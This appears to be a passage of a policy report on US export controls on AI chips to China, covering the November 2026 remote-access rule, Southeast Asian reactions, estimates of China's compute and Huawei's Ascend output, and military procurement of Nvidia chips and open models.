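Companies began adjusting before BIS released the rule. Nvidia reportedly asked foreign cloud companies to get at least 51% of their revenue from outside China (Udinmwen, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, 2026). That would still have allowed a large provider to rent tens of thousands of chips to Chinese customers. Four days before the rule's release, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that Chinese companies were trying to reserve computing capacity abroad (Bot Mutiny, *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports*, 2026).

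AsiaOne reports that by early December Tencent was considering moving up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, and that Alibaba and ByteDance were also shifting money. None had settled on an amount, because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Moonshot warned that losing access to overseas compute could lengthen the time between its major models from six months to more than a year.

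These statements come from companies that want the rule relaxed, but their spending plans are consistent with them. Chinese cloud companies' total investment in AI is expected to slow, which suggests that they cannot simply replace rented Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. The rule has also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories abroad. TSMC has suspended some of their advanced orders and steered them towards much older manufacturing processes. Chinese designers may therefore gain customers while losing part of their supply.

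### Reactions in South-East Asia

Malaysia has the most to lose among the five countries. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing, 35% of all approved investment (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres should comply with the American rules but asked Washington to clarify how licences would work and what services operators could provide to third parties. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips illegally (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

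Banks had already become cautious. Three days before the rule's release, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had slowed. The investigation of Megaspeed was probably one reason, so the rule cannot explain the whole slowdown. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on the Entity List, and Malaysia told data centres not to serve them.

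A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity companies have signed up to build in South-East Asia may never be built. Some of it might not have been built anyway. The manager said operators reserve more electricity than they need because the possible profit outweighs the penalty for not using it. American companies building in Malaysia can still import chips without a licence if they have no large Chinese customers.

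Singapore mostly defended its reputation in response. A government spokesperson said the country did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Two weeks after the rule came out, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation on export rules (AsiaOne, 2026, *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres*), but the licence requirement remained in place.

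The Jakarta chips were already a prominent case in Indonesia. Brazil is the only one of the five countries outside South-East Asia. ByteDance's TikTok announced plans for a very large data centre there in December 2025, which may be one reason for Washington's concern.

BIS threatened to impose import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export-control system on countries that tolerate evasion. These threats give Malaysia and Singapore a strong reason to help enforce an American rule, even though they bear part of its costs.

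### Beijing's objection

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), but did not specify them. Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026) notes that the warning came days before a planned meeting between Xi and Trump.

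Such a threat from China has worked before, when its rare-earth controls led Washington to suspend the affiliates rule. The new rule gives Trump a similar concession to offer, because BIS can approve more licences or delay enforcement without repealing the rule.

### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would take a more direct approach by letting BIS control a foreign customer's use of a chip over a network, even if nobody ships the chip anywhere. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it was not yet law when BIS issued its rule. It is not among the three chip bills that the House reportedly added to the defence bill in December.

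The act would strengthen the legal basis for controlling remote access by giving BIS explicit power over it. The November rule depends on a shipment or a change in how an operator uses its chips. Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals "contestable". An operator challenging those claims could cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014, but its case would be much weaker if the act became law.

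The act would also allow BIS to cover data centres inside the United States. The November rule applies to overseas data centres, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia.

### What the rule can and cannot reach

Large operators have strong reasons to comply. A company that rents out 15,000 Blackwells will want newer chips in two or three years, and almost all of the best ones depend on American technology. Losing access to them would cost most cloud companies far more than losing a Chinese customer. Large clusters are also hard to hide, because they need a lot of power and their operators have to arrange financing.

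The threat is much weaker against a company with no plans to buy more chips. An operator created for a single Chinese contract could keep earning money from the chips it already has until they wear out. BIS could put it on the Entity List, which would make spare parts and repairs harder to get. But BIS could not easily switch off the chips.

Small rentals are another gap. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres. Slow links between the sites would make it hard to train one model on all 7,000, but the company could still run ten separate experiments, serve customers or have models write answers for reinforcement learning. These uses take up much of an AI developer's compute. Morrison Foerster expect companies to comment on how BIS adds up compute, which also matters for operators with several small Chinese customers.

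BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos people see. This spares online shops and social media companies, but the same chips can train language models. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops leading AI models. Inspectors can count its chips much more easily than they can check what the chips run, so a false claim that they were used only for recommendations would be hard to detect without access to the company's records.

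Customers can also hide who owns them. Chip smugglers placed orders through front companies, and a Chinese developer could rent computing power the same way. The provider would have some advantages over a chip seller, because it can monitor payments, network traffic and patterns of use throughout the contract. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, two researchers on AI governance, argued in 2023 that such oversight allows more precise control over cloud access than over chip ownership. A provider can cut off a suspicious customer in minutes, but a seller cannot take back a chip that is already in Shenzhen.

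The best argument for continuing to allow some rentals is that American and allied providers earn money from their Chinese customers, can monitor them and can cut them off. Stopping all rentals would give Chinese companies more reason to buy smuggled chips or use Huawei's. But a provider cannot take back a model once a customer has trained it and downloaded the weights. Case-by-case review lets BIS distinguish between a bank running a customer-service model and a developer training a successor to Kimi K3, if it has enough staff to investigate the applications before the February deadline.

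## How much computing power China had by late 2026

China gets its AI computing power from legally imported chips, Chinese-designed chips, smuggled chips, and chips rented abroad. Estimates of China's share of the world total range from about 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different sources.

### Adding up the four sources

ChinaTalk counted all four sources and estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e) around the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Its companion article gives 2.7 million. The table adds the sources one at a time and compares each running total with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by then.

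| Source | H100e | Running total | Share of world sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips imported legally | 460,000 | 0.46 million | 2% |
| Huawei's chips | 701,000 | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Other Chinese designers' chips | 203,000 | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 2.84 million | 14% |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of world AI compute at the end of 2025. That matches the second row fairly well, because Epoch AI counted only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and left out smuggled and rented ones. By the same count, Google alone owned about 25%.

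Epoch AI's customs study of October 2026 gave a higher figure, with about 10% of AI compute since 2022 ending up in China and 72% in the United States, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The study combines trade records with China's own production, so it measures where chips are, not who owns them. A smuggled server can appear if Chinese customs recorded the import, and a chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia counts as Malaysian. The result is therefore closest to the fourth row.

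ChinaTalk is most confident about legal imports, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts, and least confident about rented chips, which it puts at 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest item in the rental estimate is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and ChinaTalk added an allowance for undiscovered deals. The three deals that reporters described in detail, in Jakarta, Osaka and Malaysia, make up only about an eighth of ChinaTalk's total. King also thinks the amount is large, and estimates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) that renting even a modest share of US cloud compute could raise China's total by over 60%.

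The delay in sending data over long distances does not seem to prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk cites it as a reason to doubt that they can. The chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside one data centre, so the customer can be far away.

### Two checks on the total

A second ChinaTalk article started from what Chinese AI systems do and worked back to the number of chips they need:

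- Chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other services need about 237,000 H100e running continuously. If 55% of the chips serving users are busy at any moment, that takes 431,000.
- Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year, a figure scaled up from DeepSeek's published total for V3. If training chips run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, that takes another 128,000.
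- Together these make about 558,000 H100e. Dividing by 20%, the assumed share of China's whole stock in use at any moment, gives 2.8 million.

The two ChinaTalk estimates were completed before they were compared, but their agreement is weak evidence. The last step divides by a guessed utilization rate of 20%, which multiplies the count by five. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The method also appears to count idle time twice, once in the first two steps and again in the 20%. The chips working at an average moment are the 237,000 plus about 34,000 for training, and dividing their sum by 20% gives only 1.4 million.

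Official Chinese figures are a better check, at least on the chips inside the country. A reader of ChinaTalk's first article pointed to a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e if officials counted 16-bit operations, or half that if they counted 8-bit operations. The first four rows of the table total 1.82 million. According to China Daily, Inner Mongolia had 297,000 petaflops of AI compute in May 2026, about one-seventh of the national total. That implies roughly 2.1 million petaflops nationally, about 30% more than five months earlier.

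### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the compute from Chinese chip designers. Its best chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. In 2026 it introduced two versions of the Ascend 950, with the same logic dies but different memory. The table uses specifications from Epoch AI and Nvidia.

| Chip | H100e | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 0.8 | 3.2 |
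| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | about 2.5 | 8.0 |

The 950 has a lower rating than the 910C, the chip it replaced, partly because its dies are smaller. The comparison also favors the 910C, because Epoch AI rated it on 16-bit numbers, as it has no built-in support for the 8-bit format. On 4-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use to run models, the B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950.

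The 950PR has a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can already make in volume. Huawei sells the chip for processing prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. The 950DT has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and is better at generating answers.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly double the 800,000 in 2025. It based this estimate on the memory available for each model. The last column below shows Epoch's unit numbers multiplied by the ratings above.

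| Chip and source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR with slower, non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C with foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT with newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100e. Nvidia will sell an estimated 5.9 million chips in the same year, which amount to 23 million H100e because each is several times as fast as an H100. Huawei therefore makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia sells, with less than 4% of the computing power. *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, gives some support for the estimate of Huawei's chip numbers. It reports that the market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in the first half of 2026. Huawei's new HBM version was due only late in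 the year.

### Why memory limits Huawei's output

SMIC can make more logic dies than Huawei has memory to pair with them. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. The report's baseline forecast for Ascend production needs at most 20,000 of those monthly wafers.

HBM is much scarcer, and other Chinese chip designers compete with Huawei for what CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, can make. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI leaves out the 950PR here, Nvidia would make almost 200 times as much compute in 2026. Two gaps multiply to produce that number:

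73 (Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM) × 2.7 (its advantage in compute per gigabyte) ≈ 200

Epoch AI expects the first gap to shrink to 11 by 2028 as Chinese memory factories expand, and the second to grow to 9 as Nvidia's chips improve, so their product would still be about 100. Huawei would then make around a million H100e a year from Chinese HBM. It could make more with smuggled HBM, but even if it obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

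According to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card by September 2026. That was 20–50% more than two months earlier, because HBM had become so expensive. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which the 950DT would offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 B300. At $37,000, it offers about half as much.

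DeepSeek wants 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips and may have to wait more than a year for them, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160000 Huawei chips to power AI push*. Outlook Business also reports that the memory shortage could limit output to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* that in December Huawei asked prospective buyers of a later chip, the 960DT, to supply their own HBM. Huawei's researchers plan to present a conference paper in February 2027 on a custom memory design with twice as many data connections as HBM4, the newest standard, but a paper is still far from volume production.

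### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei makes up for some of the weakness of its chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs so that each can exchange data with any other at full speed. Nvidia's comparable Blackwell system links 72 chips. Each Ascend is only a third as fast as a Blackwell, but the Huawei system has five times as many chips, which gives it almost double the total 16-bit speed, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*.

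The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due to connect up to 8,192 chips, or about 4,100 H100e. At that size, Huawei cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. It links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group, and eight groups in the full system, and data travelling between groups has to share connections. Huawei advertises one terabyte per second per chip in each direction. That figure measures how fast a chip can put data into the network, and delivery to a chip in another group can be slower.

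Large systems like this suit mixture-of-experts models, which many Chinese developers use. The developer can spread a model's experts over many chips, so that each weak chip holds and runs only a few. This requires more communication and more optical parts that can fail, and the software has to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even a 72-chip system. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best on systems, but notes that Huawei has not published the network measurements needed to judge how well the SuperPoD works as a whole.

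### The roadmap to 2030

Huawei plans to double the performance of its AI chips in 2027 with the Ascend 960 and again in late 2028 with the 970. SMIC's next process will probably increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which lower yields. The planned chips also need much faster memory, with bandwidth per chip rising from 4 terabytes per second to 14.4 in the 970.

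If Huawei manages all this, the 970 will nearly match the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 about four years after the B200's release. In the meantime, Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to grow from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold in 2027.

Huawei is trying stacked logic layers on phone chips before it uses them in an Ascend AI chip in 2030, and yield is a good reason to start with phones. If 70% of 137 mm² phone dies worked, only about 12% of 800 mm² AI dies would work at the same defect rate. If Huawei bonded untested dies in pairs, about half of the phone stacks would work, but only 1–2% of the AI stacks would. Testing the dies before bonding would avoid much of that waste, and the US has not restricted the machines for that kind of bonding.

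Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make 12–18 million H100e in 2030. That would be 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, but still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Individual data centres are easier to check than national totals, because they are visible from space. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 81,000 H100e by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI identified the buildings in operation partly by the coloured smears that spinning cooling fans leave in satellite images. It estimated the number of chips from the buildings' reported capacity, assuming that about 76% of the racks were full. Another building should bring the site to 104,000 H100e around the end of December.

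Horinger has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so Colossus 2 must have the equivalent of around 1.2 million H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 36 days at Horinger and two and a half days at Colossus 2.

China has a bigger data centre than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes it as having an estimated 123,000 H100e of Ascend 910Cs, possibly for ByteDance. That is still only about a tenth of Colossus 2. Either Chinese site could train a larger model than any that DeepSeek has described, if its software worked well enough.

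Inner Mongolia plans to invest 731 billion yuan in computing, and projects already running account for less than 8% of that, according to Trivium China (2026). Trivium China does not think the plan assumes access to Nvidia chips, so the plan depends on Chinese chipmakers expanding fast enough to fill its data centers.

### A forecast for 2026, and what happened

Erich Grunewald, a researcher who has studied chip smuggling, forecast that China would acquire computing power equivalent to about 320,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. The central estimate is about 800,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), counting each B300 as 2.5 H100e. He expected licensed H200s to supply about 60% of that computing power.

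| Source | Forecast, H100e | Later evidence, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 480,000 | 80,000–96,000 |
| Ascends made in China | 200,000 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad | 120,000 | No estimate yet |

The H200 forecast was about five times too high because Beijing kept most of the chips out. Other analysts also took large H200 sales seriously. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated that the H200 orders under discussion would give Chinese developers four times as much compute as China could make in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would exceed China's own output until 2028 or 2029, but China actually received about 3% of that number.

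If Epoch AI is right, Grunewald underestimated Huawei's production. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) did limit production, as he expected, but Huawei designed a chip that doesn't use HBM and had foreign memory left over. On these figures, H200s and Ascends alone come to about 970,000 H100 equivalents, more than his total of 800,000, and smuggled chips would raise the figure further.

A rough estimate for the end of 2026 is 3.2 to 3.4 million H100e in China, plus a million or more rented abroad. China had 1.82 million H100e a year earlier. The estimate adds 880,000 from Huawei, 90,000 in H200s, perhaps 130,000 from other Chinese designers, and 310,000–480,000 in smuggled chips if smuggling continued at its 2025 pace. Some of the new chips will not be running by then.

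China's stock of computing power nearly doubled in a year, but the world's grew faster. Chip designers sold the equivalent of about 13 million H100s in 2025. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, the world total would be about 53 million, and the share inside China would have fallen from 9% to about 6%.

### What rated speed leaves out

H100e figures measure only arithmetic performance, so they understate some Chinese holdings. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which are equivalent to only 224,000 H100s in arithmetic performance but about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth. Bandwidth often matters more for serving a chatbot, so China is much better supplied for that use than the H100e figures suggest.

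Software can limit how much useful computing power China gets from Huawei's chips. Epoch AI cites a test in which one program for running models produced almost five times as much text as another on identical Nvidia hardware. Huawei's software, CANN, is years less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on site, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips. It does not plan to use its 160,000 new Ascends for training.

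The gap may be closing. Huawei's Ascend 950 supports the style of programming that Nvidia's tools use, and DeepSeek has released software that lets developers write for Huawei and Nvidia chips with the same commands, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If it is true, large training runs are already possible on Chinese hardware, though perhaps at a much higher cost than on Nvidia's.

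Electricity is part of that cost. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e. An eight-chip H200 server needs at most about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and Nvidia's newer chips are more efficient. But China can build power plants quickly, and Inner Mongolia has plenty of wind and sun, so for now chips are scarcer than power.

### The case that Western estimates are too low

The best evidence for a higher total comes from IDC's count of Nvidia chips. IDC says Nvidia shipped 2.2 million AI chips in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, and another 678,000 in the first half of 2026. ChinaTalk counted only 1.5 million H20s in all the time that Nvidia sold them freely. IDC's figures also imply that about a million Nvidia chips reached China in the second half of 2025, when Nvidia's H20 sales there had almost stopped. The 678,000 chips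 shipped in 2026 came before the first H200 deliveries.

IDC did not say which products made up the 678,000 chips. They would add about 100,000 H100e if all were as slow as the H20, and 1.7 million if all were Blackwells, which is two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate of all smuggling through 2025. Many were probably weaker cards that need no licence, but even a modest share of Blackwells would suggest that the smuggling estimates are too low. IDC's figure for Huawei's output in 2025 is close to Epoch AI's, so there is no obvious reason to dismiss IDC's count.

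The rough count may be too low for other reasons. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks shipped more in early 2026 than a year before, but Epoch AI's ownership figure includes only Huawei. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, notes that Huawei is shipping HBM without naming its source, so Huawei may have more than outsiders know. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because they cover only systems that researchers could verify. If the customs study's share of 10% still held at the end of 2026, China would have about 5 million H100e, well above the 3.2 to 3.4 million in the rough count.

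A total several times higher is hard to believe, though. Chinese officials have no clear reason to understate China's compute, and their figure for 2025 is close to the Western ones, although it may leave out military systems or smuggled chips. Chinese companies also behave as if compute is scarce. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, says the company's Ascend chips have probably overtaken Nvidia's in China but that supply falls far short of demand, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网).

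Market share is also a poor measure of the ability to train leading models. Chinese chips passed 50% of China's market by July 2026, but Nvidia's still dominated the largest training runs (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). The fastest Nvidia chips available to Chinese developers are mostly smuggled or rented. These two sources, which nobody can count accurately, make up just over half of ChinaTalk's total.

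## Military AI in China and Russia under the controls, 2022–2026

The US government has justified the controls mainly on military grounds, citing uses that range from logistics and autonomous systems to the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security also described an indirect risk, that China could train advanced AI models on restricted chips and then use the models to improve its weapons and surveillance. China's shortage of computing power therefore serves the stated purpose of the controls only if it also holds back China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). But an army needs far fewer chips than a national AI industry, and its government can supply it first.

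### How much computing each use needs

| Military use | What it typically runs on | Do the chip limits cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a drone or recognising a target on board | One small module | No |
| Translating messages, sorting satellite images | One graphics card to a few servers | Only the faster chips |
| Running a large language model on a closed network | One or two servers with eight AI chips each | Yes, but Huawei's chips can do it too |
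| Simulating airflow, radar signatures or nuclear explosions | A few dozen chips to a whole supercomputer | Only the faster chips |
| Training a leading general model | Tens of thousands of AI chips for months | Yes |

The limits start at a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,600. At launch, Nvidia advertised its Jetson Orin NX, a module for robots and cameras, as running 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 50 trillion without skipping zeros. Its TPP is therefore 50 × 8 = 400, a quarter of the lowest threshold. BIS could hardly restrict chips that slow without also restricting much ordinary electronics.

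Running a trained language model takes more computing power, but not much by industry standards. DeepSeek's V3 takes up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, so it fits in the 768 gigabytes of memory on one server with eight H20s.

Designing nuclear weapons takes less computing power than a reader of the rules might assume. The United States had already designed and tested every basic warhead type in its present stockpile by 1993, when the world's fastest computer, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, performed about 60 billion operations a second on 64-bit numbers. One H100 has a peak speed about a thousand times higher. Faster machines let designers simulate explosions in more detail, which is valuable to China because it stopped nuclear testing in 1996. But China also builds supercomputers with its own processors.

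The controls therefore have the most leverage over the training of large general models. McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that, as far as they know, commercial companies train China's best models, not the government. If so, the controls affect the PLA's most advanced AI mainly by slowing companies such as DeepSeek.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

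The PLA publishes many of its requests to suppliers. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024 and found the PLA seeking AI for command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. WireScreen, a company that tracks Chinese businesses, published the largest study of chips, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It covers more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025, and more than 540 of them name a particular chip.

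| Nvidia chip | Records that name it | Status for China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | Legal for most buyers until October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | Legal for most buyers until October 2023 |

These are numbers of records, not chips, and some of the A100 requests date from before the ban. The records also don't prove what the study's title claims. They show that suppliers agreed to deliver chips, but not that the chips were delivered, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) and The Wire China. However, the PLA presumably keeps its most sensitive purchases secret, so public records could miss some of the most important ones.

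Most of the orders that researchers describe are small. McFaul and Bresnick report that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures with the help of DeepSeek and Qwen models. In January 2024 a unit of the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare, wanted four A100 servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Password cracking suits small purchases because each chip can try its own guesses without exchanging data with the others.

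The largest contract WireScreen found, worth about $55 million, was for a 474-node cluster at the blacklisted National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). If every node had eight AI chips, the cluster would have about 3,800, roughly an eighth of the number needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP. But the price comes to $116,000 per node, well below the usual price of a server with eight H100s, so many of the nodes probably had fewer or weaker chips.

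### Resellers and rented servers inside China

Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches military aircraft and missiles, has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s from a Chinese reseller for 874,700 yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Unless the price included other equipment, the university paid about $65,000 per chip, probably more than twice the price of an H200 in a licensed sale.

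Renting was much cheaper. In January 2026 the university's cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts, each worth about 441,000 yuan, for access to servers with eight H200s each. If each contract provided one server around the clock, the school paid about 10.8 yuan, or $1.60, per chip-hour. That is below the $2 DeepSeek assumed when it estimated the cost of training V3 on the weaker H800.

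Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s in China under the new licensing policy when the school signed those contracts. Either the chips had therefore reached China without a US licence or the servers were in another country, and it is unclear from AsiaOne's report which was the case.

Commercial data centres also serve the armed forces directly. WireScreen describes a 20-million-yuan agreement under which the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force could buy machine-hours from Paratera, a company that sells computing power. At the university's rate, that sum would rent about 210 H200s for a year. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies to data centres outside China, so it would not cover such an agreement if the servers were in China. BIS could act against Paratera, but according to the Congressional Research Service, it has had trouble inspecting even licensed users in China.

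Military buyers also hide Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so the purchase looks domestic. WireScreen identified 374 supplier firms, including one-person companies and a food trader that became a chip distributor on the day it changed its name. A separate review by The Wire China found that at least 23 of Nvidia's listed Chinese partners have won contracts since 2022 with buyers that the United States blacklisted for military ties, though the records do not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

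The known volumes remain tiny. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Even if they bought a hundred times as many, those chips would provide only about 1% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates was smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

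The controls slowed some buyers. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which builds supercomputers for the PLA, failed to complete some purchases after the rules of 2022 and 2023 and had to advertise them again in another form. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen study, told The New York Times that the PLA lowered some technical requirements and took about a year to find new suppliers. For orders this small, the disruption was real but temporary.

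### Commercial models on military networks

The PLA can use AI models without training its own. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a military unit can download a model and run it on a network with no internet connection.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and by March a Chinese military unit in Anhui wanted a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek's models. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools over about six months of that year. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders, as well as one that named Qwen, but could not verify all of those in the Jamestown study.

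The requests McFaul and Bresnick describe include one for translation, document writing and flight-path analysis, another for commanding a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third for "psychological attack" and propaganda. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), military buyers in 2026 also sought servers for a command system that would use both Qwen and DeepSeek, and software to help write medical records. The article draws on an investigation by two House committees, which did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

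Supporters of the controls see the PLA's use of civilian models as the best reason to cover all of China. A ban on sales to the PLA alone could not have kept it from getting DeepSeek's V3 or R1, because DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s that a civilian company could buy legally. If having fewer chips makes the best Chinese models worse, the models the PLA uses will be worse too.

This effect is limited, however, because the PLA can use any published model, including foreign ones. In 2024 researchers linked to the PLA described a military chatbot, ChatBIT, that they had built on Meta's Llama. If Chinese companies were weaker, the PLA would therefore lose only the difference in capability between the best Chinese open model and the best open model from anywhere else. In 2026 most of the best open models were Chinese, so that difference was probably substantial, but American developers could shrink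 it by publishing stronger models.

A small lag may matter most in cyberattacks, because defenders need time to fix the flaws that a new model can find. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open model from Zhipu (Z.ai), which has been on the Entity List since January 2025, could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview only five months earlier. If the developer's comparison is right, the controls gave defenders less time in this case than the average lag of seven or eight months.

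### Whether the PLA needs Nvidia

Jensen Huang has said the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, because of the security risk. Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than appear in the procurement records. He said China had enough domestic chips for every military use, "with millions to spare".

The records contradict Huang's claim if he meant that the PLA avoids American chips. Military units kept requesting them by name, even when Huawei's were available, probably in large part because laboratories would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips to run on Huawei's. The claim that the PLA could manage without Nvidia is more plausible. Many of its requests specify domestic technology, and Huawei's estimated output of 1.5 million chips in 2026 could cover thousands of military orders for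 one or two servers each.

Rizzo's comparison with 100,000-chip systems is less convincing, because a military unit needs only a few servers to crack passwords or run DeepSeek. But needing so few chips also weakens the case for the controls, since enforcement could not plausibly keep every batch of 16 chips out of a country that smugglers supply with hundreds of thousands.

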